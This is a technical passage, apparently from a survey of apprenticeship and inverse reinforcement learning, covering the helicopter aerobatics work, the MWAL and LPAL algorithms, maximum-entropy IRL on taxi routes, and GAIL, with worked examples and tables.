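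The proof uses a result called the Simulation Lemma. Suppose that the model's transition probabilities are within ε of the truth for some set of state-action pairs, and that a policy stays inside this set for a whole run with probability at least 1 − η. Then

|true return − return in the model| ≤ H²εR + ηHR.

The first term allows for an error of size ε at each of H steps, where each error can affect a total reward of about HR. The second allows for losing the whole reward in the runs that leave the set. So a model only needs to be accurate where a policy goes to predict that policy's return well.

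After enough demonstrations, the model is accurate for the pairs that the teacher visits often, so it predicts the teacher's return well. The learner could have chosen the teacher's policy, so the policy it did choose must have looked at least about as good in the model. If that policy turns out to be clearly worse on the real system, the model must have overestimated its return. After allowing for estimation errors, Abbeel and Ng find that the overestimate is at least α/8.

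The Simulation Lemma implies that such an error is possible only if the policy visits badly modelled pairs. Setting ε = α/(16H²R) makes the first term α/16. The second term must then be at least α/16, so each run has a probability of at least α/(16HR) of reaching a pair whose error exceeds ε. Those visits supply data on the badly modelled pairs. There are finitely many pairs, and each needs a limited number of visits before its estimate is accurate, so the failures must eventually stop.

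The bound on the number of rounds is of order H⁵R³|S|³|A|/α³ times a logarithm, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Even with two states, two actions, H = 10, R = 1, α = 1 and a 5 per cent chance of error, the bound is about 48 billion rounds. The theorem shows that the growth is polynomial, but it is little help in estimating how long a real project would take.

A helicopter's position and speed vary continuously, so a learner cannot count visits to each state. For this case Abbeel and Ng assume that the next state is a linear function of known features of the current state and of the control inputs, plus random noise. The number of rounds is then polynomial in the dimension of the state. Later data come from policies that depend on earlier data, so Abbeel and Ng let an adversary choose the later data in their proof. The true parameters fit the teacher's runs better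 than any inaccurate ones, by a margin that grows with the number of runs, and the chance that later data reverse this margin shrinks exponentially as the margin grows.

As in 2004, the teacher does not have to be good. The proof needs an initial model that is accurate for at least one good policy, so a few good demonstrations among many bad ones are enough.

### What a single run may do

The theorem concerns expected reward and the number of failed policies. It does not guarantee that any particular run is safe, and its proof relies on failed policies entering badly modelled states.

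How dangerous this is depends partly on what the model predicts for untried actions. The two-state example shows this if we add a third state, a wreck that the agent can never leave. The rewards are 0.5 in A, 1 in B and 0 in the wreck. The teacher always stays in A, and nobody has tried switching, which actually leads to the wreck. If the model predicts by default that switching leads to B, the first policy switches and wrecks the machine in every test run. The next model includes this outcome, so the next policy stays in A and the loop stops. If the default prediction is the wreck, the first policy already stays in A. Both cases count as successes under the theorem, which also assumes that each run starts afresh, as if a new machine were always available.

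Abbeel and Ng's case for safety is therefore practical. They expected policies that try to do the task well to be gentler than policies that explore. They had flown many dozens of the former, and none had deliberately jerked the helicopter about the way the pilot had before the crash.

### The first flips, rolls and funnels

In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) applied the loop to a competition-class radio-controlled helicopter about 1.4 metres long. They report the first autonomous flips and low-speed rolls, and two kinds of funnel, in which the helicopter flies sideways in a circle with its nose or tail pointing to the centre. They never needed more than three rounds of the loop.

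For the flips and rolls, the model came from five minutes of flight in which the pilot moved each of the four controls back and forth at varying rates. The helicopter stayed upright throughout because the sensors were less accurate upside down. The model still applied to inverted flight because of an assumption from physics that the forces on a helicopter, apart from gravity, depend on its motion relative to its own body and not on which way up it is. This first model was good enough for the flips and rolls, but the funnels took two rounds of the loop.

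The team also tried using the 2004 algorithm to find weights for a reward with 24 features, such as squared errors in position and sudden changes in the controls. The algorithm's guarantee does not cover every intermediate policy, and the weights it produced along the way often led to policies that were unsafe to fly. A bad policy is harmless in a simulator but can crash a real helicopter. The team therefore set the weights by hand, raising or lowering those for the features on which the helicopter differed most from the pilot. For example, the helicopter's first flips oscillated, unlike the pilot's, so the team increased the penalty on sudden changes in the controls.

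### One trajectory from several imperfect flights

A controller for a flip needs a target trajectory, and writing one by hand is difficult because the helicopter must be physically able to follow it. A pilot can demonstrate one instead, but even an expert's flights contain mistakes. Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, inferred the pilot's intended trajectory from several imperfect demonstrations.

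Averaging the recordings at each moment does not work. One flight may be half a second ahead of another, so the average would combine different parts of the manoeuvre. Even with perfect timing, the average may be a path that no helicopter can fly. Coates and colleagues instead treat the intended trajectory as hidden and each demonstration as a noisy observation of it. Their statistical model allows for four things:

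- The pilot may fly parts of the manoeuvre faster or slower than intended.
- The helicopter may drift slowly away from its intended position.
- The general model of the dynamics may make the same errors at the same point in every flight.
- The engineers may know something about the manoeuvre, for example that a good flip stays in one place.

The hidden trajectory and the time alignment of the recordings are both unknown, but standard methods can estimate either one from the other. The algorithm starts with an evenly spaced alignment and uses a Kalman smoother, which combines noisy measurements with a model of motion, to estimate the trajectory and the size of the errors. It then realigns each recording with that trajectory by dynamic time warping, a technique from speech recognition that finds the best match between two sequences of different speeds. These two steps repeat until the algorithm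 converges. It is not guaranteed to find the best solution overall, but it worked well in the experiments by Coates and colleagues.

The result can be better than any single demonstration because the pilot's mistakes vary. If five flights had independent errors of 2 metres at some point, their average would have a typical error of 2/√5, or about 0.9 metres. A mistake the pilot makes every time would remain unless the engineers' knowledge corrected it. In the experiments, the inferred loops were rounder and more consistent than the pilot's, although nobody had specified in the algorithm that loops should be round.

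The aligned recordings also improve the model of the dynamics. Airflow around the helicopter affects its motion but is hard to measure. In some manoeuvres, the general model's predictions of vertical acceleration were wrong by up to three times the acceleration of gravity. But the airflow tends to be similar each time the helicopter reaches the same point in a manoeuvre, so Coates and colleagues fitted a separate model to each moment of the trajectory, giving most weight to data from within a second or two of that moment.

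### Computing the controls

The controller builds on the linear quadratic regulator, a method for systems with linear dynamics and a quadratic penalty on deviations from the target. In this setting, dynamic programming finds the optimal policy exactly, and each control input is a linear function of the current deviation. A helicopter's dynamics are nonlinear, so the algorithm approximates them as linear around a predicted trajectory, solves the simplified problem, predicts the new trajectory and repeats. This finds only a local optimum, without the global guarantee that convexity gives when optimizing over the occupancy polytope.

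Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, describe the complete system. A computer on the ground recalculates the controls 20 times a second. It plans two seconds ahead and uses a precomputed estimate of the cost of the rest of the flight. In stronger winds, this replanning let the helicopter complete manoeuvres it could not manage with a fixed sequence of controllers.

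For each new manoeuvre, the pilot flew about ten demonstrations, and the team used the best five or so. The table lists separately what came from his flights and what the engineers supplied.

| Part of the system | From the pilot's flights | From the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Numerical coefficients and corrections for each moment of a manoeuvre | The form of the equations and the choice of variables |
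| Target trajectory | Path, timing and control inputs | Advice such as "stay in place" or "keep to a vertical plane" |
| Reward | In 2006, a comparison that guided the choice of weights; later, the target to follow | The features and their weights |
| Controller | Nothing directly | The control method, planning horizon and penalty on abrupt changes |

With a good target trajectory, the choice of reward mattered much less. Abbeel and colleagues found that a fairly wide range of penalties worked well, probably because the helicopter could fly very close to the inferred trajectory. This was often not the case with targets written by hand.

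### The manoeuvres and the pilot

The helicopter flew continuous flips and rolls, loops, stall turns and two complete airshows with many manoeuvres in rapid succession. It also flew the tic-toc, in which it swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum with its tail towards the ground. Repeated attempts with a hand-written trajectory had failed, but the inferred one worked on the first attempt. The root-mean-square position error in the first airshow was 3.29 metres, and adding data from the autonomous flights to the model reduced it to 1.75 metres. This repeated the 2005 loop, although Abbeel and colleagues thought the theorem's assumption of a correct model was highly unlikely to hold for their helicopter.

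The evidence that the helicopter outflew its pilot is mostly qualitative. The plots show it following the target more consistently than he did, but the controller was designed to follow that target. The pilot, who had also built the helicopters, agreed that it flew better than he had in his demonstrations. For in-place rolls, the clearest measurement compares the controller with the team's earlier one rather than with the pilot. The spread in position was 2.3 metres, down from 4.6. For the 2006 funnels, Abbeel and colleagues reported a typical position error of 1.5 metres over twelve circuits. They wrote that expert pilots could keep this up for one or two circuits at most, but gave no measurements of such pilots.

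### Landing without an engine

The team also taught the helicopter autorotation, an emergency landing without engine power. Air flowing through the rotor during the descent must keep it spinning fast enough to prevent a crash, and the pilot uses the rotor's stored energy to slow the helicopter just before touchdown.

Their controller glides with a target rotor speed of 1,150 revolutions per minute, begins to brake 9 metres above the ground and is meant to stop at half a metre. The team built the model from ten minutes of demonstrated autorotations and ten minutes of powered flight. During the autorotations the pilot made only small, gentle movements, because large ones could use up the rotor's energy. The team could estimate the effect of large movements from the powered flights.

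Abbeel and colleagues performed the manoeuvre 25 times, and every landing was gentle and without damage. This is strong evidence that the method works, but at the 95 per cent confidence level it is still compatible with a damage rate of up to about 11 per cent.

The pilot preferred to approach fast because he could judge height well and time the braking precisely. The helicopter's instruments measured height less well than he could, though they measured rotor speed better. The team therefore slowed down his best demonstration, which made it safer for the helicopter.

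### How demonstrations made learning safer

These projects trained controllers to fly at the limits of a helicopter's abilities without running a policy designed to explore. The pilot's flights supplied data from states he had flown through safely, and the controllers' target trajectories were close to his. For the autorotations, this meant the team did not have to test large control movements where they were most dangerous.

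The restriction was not strict. The first autonomous flips used a model based only on upright flight. Later, after demonstrations of ordinary flips, the helicopter performed "chaos", a maneuver in which it flips while spinning around its vertical axis at 320 degrees per second. In both cases the engineers relied on their knowledge of physics to go beyond the data. A state that a pilot survives may also still be unsafe for a computer with different sensors, as the change to the landing approach illustrates.

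The team had no formal guarantee that the controllers would still work if the air density or the helicopter's mass or engine changed. They relied on simulation and many successful flights, which they pointed out is also the only assurance we have for human pilots. A human also stayed in charge, because the computer's commands reached the helicopter only while a safety pilot held down a switch on the transmitter.

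## 2007 and 2008: Apprenticeship learning as a game and as a linear program

The helicopter engineers improved on their pilot's flights partly by adding what they knew about a good manoeuvre. The 2004 algorithm cannot use such knowledge. In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, objected that its guarantee is two-sided, so the apprentice can do neither much worse nor much better than the expert. The "nasty" apprentice of 2004 hit other cars as its teacher did, although its designers knew that collisions are bad. Syed and Schapire found a way to use this knowledge, and their guarantee limits only how much worse than the expert the apprentice can be.

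### A game against the unknown reward

The true reward is again a weighted sum of k known features, w*·φ(s), but now the features lie between −1 and 1, and the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Increasing one feature while the others stay fixed therefore never lowers the reward, so the designer has to give each feature the right sign. For example, a collision feature must be higher when the car is not touching another car.

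The size of each weight remains unknown. Syed and Schapire therefore look for the mixed policy ψ with the best worst-case lead over the expert:

v* = max over ψ of min over w of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E].

This is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The apprentice picks a policy, and an opponent called nature picks the weights that minimize the apprentice's return relative to the expert's. Nature is included because the designer doesn't know the true weights. The true weights can be no worse for the apprentice than the ones nature picks, so under them the apprentice's return is at least the expert's return plus v*.

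The quantity in brackets is a weighted average of k differences, one per feature, so it is smallest when all the weight is on the feature with the smallest difference. Therefore v* is the largest margin by which the apprentice can exceed the expert on every feature at once.

### When the apprentice can beat the expert

The value v* is never negative, because the apprentice could always choose the expert's policy, which makes every difference zero. Syed and colleagues gave this short proof in 2008. The 2007 proof is longer because it allows only mixtures of deterministic policies. It uses von Neumann's minimax theorem, which implies that the value is the same if nature chooses the reward first. Some deterministic policy is then optimal for that reward, so it does at least as well as the expert.

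The theorem also shows that v* is positive exactly when no admissible weights make the expert optimal. If some admissible weights do, nature can choose them and no policy can outperform the expert, so v* = 0. Otherwise, some policy outperforms the expert whatever weights nature chooses, so v* > 0.

In the two-state example, the expert's shares of time in A and B are (0.75, 0.25). Suppose the designer knows that B is good and makes the share of time in B the only feature. No policy can spend more than 0.5 of its time in B, and the apprentice reaches this limit by switching to B immediately and staying there. Scaled by 1 − γ, v* is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The demonstration does not affect this policy, because a single feature with a known sign turns the task into ordinary reinforcement learning.

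With one feature per state, as in 2004, the apprentice instead has to match the expert exactly. The two shares sum to 1, so any gain in B is an equal loss in A. The smaller difference is therefore at most zero, and it is zero only at the expert's shares, (0.75, 0.25).

### When the assumed sign is wrong

The improvement depends on the designer being right about B. If the true reward is −1 in B and 0 in A, the expert's scaled return is −0.25 and the apprentice's is −0.5, so the apprentice does 0.25 worse than the expert instead of 0.25 better. Plain matching would have given the apprentice the same return as the expert in both cases.

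This does not contradict the guarantee, which assumes that the features can express the true reward. Syed and Schapire allow for some misfit by adding 2ε_R/(1 − γ) to the permitted shortfall, where ε_R is the largest error in the reward at any state. Here the only admissible reward is 1 in B and the true one is −1, so ε_R = 2 and the extra term is 8. Every policy's unscaled return lies between −1 and 0, so no policy can fall short by more than 1, and the bound rules none out.

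A designer who is unsure whether a feature should raise or lower the reward can include both the feature and its negation. Syed (2010) proves in his doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*, that the optimal apprentice must then match the expert on that feature. If its total were higher than the expert's, its total for the negated feature would be lower, so the smallest difference would be negative. This is impossible because v* is at least zero. Including the negation of every feature reduces the method to plain imitation.

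A designer can also double only the doubtful features, for instance lane position but not collisions. But even one such pair reduces v* to zero, because no policy can beat the expert on both a feature and its negation. The guarantee for the remaining features is then only that the apprentice does no worse than the expert.

Syed shows that rescaling the features can change which policies are optimal in the game. The game compares a lead in speed with a lead in collision avoidance, and changing from miles to kilometres per hour makes every lead in speed a larger number. The apprentice still does no worse than the expert after rescaling.

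Prior knowledge can also be less rigid than a fixed sign. In *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, Junca and Leiva (2025) let the designer guess the whole cost function, where a cost is a negative reward. Their method penalises learned costs for differing from this guess and allows for experts who are not optimal. Without the penalty, it reduces to the earlier min-max problem. They describe rewards with non-negative weights summing to 1 as one of the two main classes in the literature and warn that finding suitable basis functions is generally not trivial.

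### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

A linear program can solve a zero-sum game from its payoff matrix. Here the matrix has a row for each feature and a column for each deterministic policy. A 16 by 16 grid with four actions has 4²⁵⁶ such policies, a number with 155 digits.

Syed and Schapire instead adapted a method that Freund and Schapire had developed for games with very large matrices. It never writes the matrix down. Each round needs only an optimal policy for a given reward and the feature expectations of that policy, exactly as in the projection algorithm. The result is MWAL, short for Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning:

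1. Give all k features the same weight.
2. Divide the weights by their sum, and use the result w to form the reward w·φ(s).
3. Find an optimal policy for this reward and compute its feature expectations μ.
4. Give each feature i the score gᵢ = [(1 − γ)(μᵢ − μ_E,i) + 2]/4, and multiply its weight by β to the power gᵢ.
5. After T rounds of steps 2 to 4, return the mixed policy that picks each of the T policies with probability 1/T.

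The constants in step 4 keep the scores between 0 and 1. Because β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k/T)) is below 1, a high score shrinks a weight more than a low one, so features on which the latest policy trails the expert count for more in the next round. In the later language of convex MDPs, this rule is one choice of cost player, the side of the game that sets the reward.

In the two-state example with one feature per state and T = 100, β is about 0.895. The weights start equal, so the reward is the same in both states and every policy is optimal. Suppose that step 3 returns "always stay" when there is a tie. This policy's share is 0.25 above the expert's in A and 0.25 below it in B, so the scores are 0.5625 and 0.4375. B's share of the weight rises from 0.5 to 0.503. B now has the higher reward, so the next policy switches to B immediately and stays there. Its scores are 0.4375 and 0.5625, which makes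 the weights equal again. The algorithm alternates between the two policies, and the final mixture has exactly the expert's shares.

### Why the number of rounds grows only with ln k

The policy in each round is a best response to the current weights, so its lead under those weights is at least v*. The average lead over all rounds is therefore also at least v*.

This average uses weights that change from round to round, whereas the true weights are fixed. Freund and Schapire's analysis closes the gap. Over T rounds, the average score under the changing weights exceeds the average under any fixed weights by at most

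√(2 ln k/T) + ln k/T.

This holds even for the fixed weights that are worst for the apprentice. Under fixed weights, the average lead over the rounds equals the lead of the final mixed policy. That policy's worst-case lead is therefore at least v* minus this small excess, multiplied by 4/(1 − γ) to convert it from scores back to returns.

The logarithm appears because the updates multiply the weights. Each feature starts with 1/k of the total weight, and repeated multiplication can make that share large in a number of steps proportional to ln k. The projection algorithm's bound grows like k ln k. Going from 64 features to 4,096 doubles ln k but multiplies k ln k by 128.

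With exact reinforcement learning and exact features, Syed and Schapire's theorem requires

T ≥ 40.5 · ln k / (ε(1 − γ))².

For the earlier values of k = 64, γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, this gives about 17,000 rounds, compared with an estimated 56,000 for the projection algorithm. Expressing every reward that the 2004 algorithm allows would take 129 features, which raises the number of rounds to about 20,000. The bound on the number of demonstrations also falls, from 100,000 to about 14,000. Syed and Schapire do not claim this smaller bound as an advantage, because they believe the same analysis applies to the projection algorithm.

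They also sketch a version for unknown transition probabilities. It estimates the transitions that the expert makes often and treats every other state-action pair as leading to a "dead state", the cautious default from the example with the wreck. The required number of demonstrations then grows with the number of states, unlike in the 2004 bounds.

### Driving better than the demonstrator

Syed and Schapire compared MWAL with the projection algorithm in a highway simulator similar to the one from 2004. The collision feature is 0 during contact with another car, the off-road feature is 0 on the grass, and each is 1/2 otherwise. The speed feature is 1/2, 3/4 or 1. The "fast" expert drives at top speed and is indifferent to collisions, while the "bad" expert drives slowly and tries to hit cars and leave the road.

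| Expert | Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast | Projection | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast | MWAL | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad | Expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad | Projection | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad | MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection algorithm reproduced both experts, including the bad one's collisions. MWAL did not imitate the bad expert, because a careful driver at medium speed is better on all three features. With the fast expert, it more than halved the collisions but did not slow down to avoid the rest. Syed explains that all the true weight might be on speed, in which case a slower apprentice would do worse than the expert.

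For the last row, Syed and Schapire set the expert's feature expectations to zero, so the algorithm maximised its own worst-case return. Syed writes that if the car drove any faster, it could not be guaranteed to avoid all the other cars.

In two of the three cases, MWAL did better than the theorem guarantees. The fast expert drives at top speed, so no policy can beat it on that feature and v* = 0. A policy that copied the expert, including its collisions, would have satisfied the guarantee. In the case without an expert, the collision feature is worth at most 1/2 per step. A slow car that never crashed or left the road would earn 1/2 on every feature, so its worst case would be as good as the medium-speed car's. Something other than the worst-case objective must have led MWAL to the better policies.

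The experiment shows how much correct signs can help. It does not test the effect of wrong signs, because the researchers gave every feature its intuitive sign and judged the drivers by the same features.

### From a mixture to a single policy

MWAL returns a mixture of T policies, which may behave quite differently from one another. Syed and colleagues' conversion replaces the mixture with one stationary policy that has the same return under every reward. The two-state example earlier illustrated this conversion. It needs the occupancy measure of each policy in the mixture, so Syed and colleagues found the optimal policy in each round by solving the dual linear program. They called this version MWAL-Dual.

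### The linear program

Once the unknown is an occupancy measure, the rounds are no longer necessary. Syed and colleagues wrote the whole problem as a single linear program, LPAL (Linear Programming Apprenticeship Learning). This carries out Abbeel and Ng's suggestion of placing conditions directly on the visitation rates. In the scaling used here, the program is:

maximise b, subject to

b ≤ Σ φᵢ(s, a) · d(s, a) − (1 − γ)μ_E,i, for every feature i,

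and to the flow constraints on d, including d(s, a) ≥ 0.

The unknowns are the number b and one share d(s, a) for each pair. The right side of the first constraint is the apprentice's lead over the expert on feature i. Since b cannot exceed any of these leads, maximising b maximises the smallest lead, which turns the max-min problem into a linear one. The flow constraints ensure that some policy achieves d. Dividing each d(s, a) by the total share of state s recovers that policy, and the optimal b is v* after scaling.

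In the two-state example with time in B as the only feature, the first constraint is b ≤ d(B, stay) + d(B, switch) − 0.25. The solution has b = 0.25 and d(A, switch) = d(B, stay) = 0.5. With one feature per state, the constraints are b ≤ share in A − 0.75 and b ≤ share in B − 0.25. The two shares sum to 1, so adding the constraints gives 2b ≤ 0. The largest possible b is therefore zero, and the apprentice matches the expert.

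LPAL is also a convex MDP. It minimises the apprentice's largest shortfall from the expert on any feature, and this objective is convex because it is the maximum of several linear functions. Unlike a distance from the expert, it can be negative when the apprentice exceeds the expert on every feature.

The linear program needs the transition probabilities, and it treats the estimate of the expert's totals as exact, which is a weakness when the recordings are unrepresentative. For a 128 by 128 grid with four actions and 64 features, it has 65,537 unknowns and 16,448 constraints, not counting the non-negativity conditions.

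### Running times

Syed and colleagues measured how many seconds each algorithm took on a desktop computer to reach 95 per cent of the expert's return, averaged over ten trials. They used gridworlds like those of 2004, in which every region has its own feature. They ran MWAL with value iteration and with policy iteration, two standard methods for finding an optimal policy.

| Grid | Regions | MWAL, value iteration | MWAL, policy iteration | MWAL-Dual | LPAL |
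|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 64 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 47 | 1.5 |
| 48 × 48 | 64 | 61 | 35 | 792 | 8.6 |
| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 2,321 | 1,402 | 1,128 | 11 |
| 128 × 128 | 64 | 406 | 308 | 4,953 | 80 |
| 256 × 256 | 64 | 1,874 | 1,470 | 29,989 | 589 |

LPAL was fastest in every test. With 64 regions, it was between 2.5 and 10 times as fast as the two standard versions of MWAL. It was more than 100 times as fast only when there were very many features. On the 48 by 48 grid, MWAL with value iteration became 38 times slower when the number of regions increased by a factor of 36, even though the bound on its number of rounds grows only with ln k. Each round computes the policy's total for every feature, and this work grows in proportion to k.

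MWAL-Dual was usually the slowest by far. Syed and colleagues suspect the overhead of calling the linear-program solver in every round.

These tests favour all the algorithms, because the expert was optimal and the learners received its exact feature expectations. The stopping point also depends on the true reward, which a real user would not know. Since the agent is always in exactly one region, no policy can exceed the expert's feature expectations on every feature. The gridworld tests therefore measure speed, but cannot show which algorithm makes better use of a poor expert.

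### Suboptimal experts and ties

Syed and colleagues made that comparison using the same driving simulator and three features. Each of three experts was optimal for one feature and mediocre on the others. The "fast" expert drove at top speed but often collided and left the road. The "avoid" expert never hit a car but drove slowly and often left the road. The "road" expert stayed on the road but drove slowly and hit cars.

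When all the true weight was on the expert's best feature, both algorithms matched the expert's return exactly. The table shows average returns over 10,000 random choices of weights.

| Expert | Expert's return | LPAL | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoid | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

Both algorithms improved on every expert, but MWAL's gains were roughly three times as large as LPAL's. The figures are oddly large. The discount factor was 0.9, so the largest possible totals are 10 for speed and 5 for each of the other features. If the random weights summed to 1, no average could exceed 20/3, or about 6.7. The figures make sense if each weight was an independent random number between 0 and 1, which allows averages up to 10. This does not affect the ranking, because rescaling all the weights changes every driver's return by the same factor.

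The two algorithms have the same theoretical guarantee, so the guarantee cannot explain the difference. Syed and colleagues suggest that LPAL breaks ties badly. Every expert here is optimal under some admissible weights, so v* = 0. The linear program's solutions then include the expert's own policy and any other policy that equals the expert on its best feature and is no worse on the others, and the solver may return any of them.

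The two-state example shows how this happens if it has two features, time in B and a constant 1. All policies have the same total for the constant feature, so b cannot exceed zero. LPAL may return a policy whose share of time in B is anywhere from the expert's 0.25 to the maximum of 0.5. MWAL always finds a policy that reaches 0.5, because the constant feature does not affect which policy is best, and the weight on B shrinks from round to round but never reaches zero.

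Syed later developed this idea using lexicographic optimality. A policy is lexicographically optimal if it maximises the smallest lead, then the second smallest among the policies that do so, and so on. MWAL tends towards such a policy because it puts more weight on features with smaller average leads. Syed proved that MWAL converges to a lexicographic optimum if the leads at that optimum all differ and β is close enough to 1.

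Without this condition, it can fail. Syed constructed three-row games in which the algorithm keeps balancing the two hardest rows and permanently neglects the third. He therefore offered lexicographic optimality only as a speculative explanation of the driving results. In their 2008 paper, Syed and colleagues recommended LPAL for problems that are large or have many features, and MWAL when the expert may be far from optimal.

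## From 2008: Entropy, adversarial training and the choice of distance

Syed's lexicographic ordering was one way to choose among policies that meet the same guarantee. Feature matching leaves a similar choice, because many policies share the expert's feature expectations, and the 2004 algorithm returns whichever mixture it reaches first. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), proposed choosing the most random behaviour that still matches those expectations.

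### Many policies with the same features

The two-state example shows how differently policies that match the expert can behave. The expert leaves A with probability 1/3 at each step and then stays in B, which gives state shares of (0.75, 0.25). With one feature per state, an agent must have the same shares to match the expert. The flow constraints imply that an agent that leaves A with probability p and B with probability q has these shares whenever p = (1 + q)/3. One such agent leaves A with probability 2/3 and always leaves B after one step. It keeps going back and forth, while the expert moves at most once.

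Ziebart and colleagues assign a probability P(ζ) to each whole path ζ. The entropy of this distribution, −Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ), measures its randomness and is largest when all paths are equally likely. They choose the distribution with the largest entropy among those whose expected feature totals equal the expert's average, f̃. Any other choice would add a preference for some paths that matching the features does not require.

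When transitions are deterministic, the solution follows from Lagrange multipliers. Let f(ζ) be the feature totals of path ζ. We need a multiplier vector θ for the condition Σ P(ζ)f(ζ) = f̃, and a number λ for the condition that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero gives

−ln P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + λ = 0, so P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f(ζ)) over all paths. The multipliers θ act as reward weights. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path e times as likely.

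The right θ is also the one that makes the demonstrations most probable. Their average log-probability is θ·f̃ − ln Z(θ), and its gradient is

f̃ − Σ P(ζ)f(ζ),

the expert's features minus the learner's. The function is concave, so following the gradient uphill leads to the global maximum, where the two sets of features are equal. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee then applies. The projection algorithm uses the same difference, but as a complete reward for the next round, whereas here it makes a small correction to the existing weights.

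In the example, a fair coin toss at every step (p = q = 1/2) satisfies p = (1 + q)/3. It makes all paths of the same length equally likely, so it is the maximum-entropy solution, with θ = 0. This policy can leave B, which the expert never does, because the features depend only on the state. With a separate feature for each state-action pair, only the expert's own policy would match.

If the expert always stayed in A, the first gradient from θ = 0 would be (1, 0) − (0.75, 0.25) = (0.25, −0.25), which raises the weight on A and lowers the weight on B. The weights would then grow in magnitude without limit, because any finite θ gives every path a positive probability.

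The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, but Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by making two passes through the states. The backward pass adds up the exponentiated rewards of all continuations from each state, and the ratios of these sums are the action probabilities. The forward pass uses these probabilities, beginning at the starting states, to calculate how often the learner visits each state. For random transitions, they use an approximation that assumes chance has only a limited effect on behaviour.

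### Predicting the routes of taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS traces covered more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They modelled the road network as a deterministic MDP with over 300,000 road segments as states, and used 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. They discarded about 30 per cent of some 13,000 trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on 7,403 trips, with the start and destination given.

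| Model | Share of distance predicted | Trips at least 90% correct | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Separate choice at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

The differences from the other models are statistically significant but modest, and travel time alone predicts most of the distance. The advantage over the junction model comes from comparing whole routes. Suppose two of three equally good routes share their first road. A model that chooses separately at each junction gives those two routes 25 per cent each and the other 50 per cent, whereas maximum entropy gives all three equal probability. A distribution over whole routes can also be used to infer where a driver is going. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used the same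 drivers' data to predict the next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination from a partly travelled route.

### Inverse reinforcement learning as distance minimisation

The maximum-entropy method still needs a list of features. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, allowed any cost function c(s, a), where a cost is a negative reward. They replaced the entropy of paths with causal entropy, H(π), the expected discounted sum of −ln π(a | s), which measures the randomness of the agent's choices but not that of the environment.

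So many possible costs would overfit a few demonstrations, so Ho and Ermon subtract a convex penalty ψ(c). Their version of IRL looks for the cost under which the expert does best relative to all other policies:

IRL: maximise over c the quantity −ψ(c) + min over π of [−H(π) + c·d] − c·d_E.

Here d is the occupancy measure of π. Reinforcement learning then finds the policy that minimises −H(π) + c·d for this cost. Ho and Ermon prove that the two steps together produce the same policy as a single minimisation:

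minimise over π: ψ*(d − d_E) − H(π).

The function ψ* is the Fenchel conjugate of ψ, so ψ*(x) is the largest value of x·c − ψ(c) over all costs c. Running IRL and then reinforcement learning therefore amounts to bringing the learner's occupancy measure close to the expert's, and ψ determines how closeness is measured.

The proof treats the problem as a game with the payoff

L(d, c) = −H(d) − ψ(c) + c·(d − d_E).

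If the cost player moves second, the largest payoff for a given d is −H(d) + ψ*(d − d_E), by the definition of the conjugate. Minimising this over d is the single problem in the theorem. IRL reverses the order and picks the c with the largest minimum payoff over d. The payoff is convex in d and concave in c, and the occupancy polytope is convex and bounded, so a minimax theorem applies and both orders give the same value. The solution of the single problem must then also minimise L for the cost that IRL found. Because −H is strictly convex in d, this minimiser is unique, so reinforcement learning with that cost finds it.

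The recovered cost is therefore a set of Lagrange multipliers for the matching problem, which explains why the 2004 algorithm could imitate an expert without finding the true reward. The theorem assumes that a best cost exists. No best cost exists when there is no penalty and the expert never leaves B, because the entropy term makes every action at least slightly probable under any finite cost.

### Old and new methods from one formula

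Each choice of ψ gives a different imitation method:

| Penalty ψ(c) | Resulting ψ*(d − d_E) | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 for an exact match, otherwise infinite | Exact occupancy matching |
| 0 if c is a weighted sum of features with weights of length at most 1, otherwise infinite | Straight-line distance between feature expectations | Abbeel and Ng, 2004 |
| 0 if c is a weighted average of features, otherwise infinite | Learner's largest excess over the expert on any feature, counted as a cost | MWAL and LPAL, 2007 and 2008 |
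| Average of −c − ln(1 − eᶜ) over the expert's pairs, for negative c | Jensen-Shannon divergence, minus a constant | GAIL, 2016 |

In the second and third rows, ψ* is the largest value of c·(d − d_E) over the permitted costs. In the second row this is the Cauchy-Schwarz bound of 2004, and in the third it is the value nature gets by choosing the worst feature in the 2007 game. The original methods have no entropy term, and Ho and Ermon recover them by scaling up the permitted costs until that term is negligible.

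Exact matching is impractical with limited data because most state-action pairs in a large environment never appear in the recordings, and the learner would have to avoid them all. But feature-based methods can miss whatever the features leave out. The method in the last row allows any negative cost and still gives a finite measure of mismatch.

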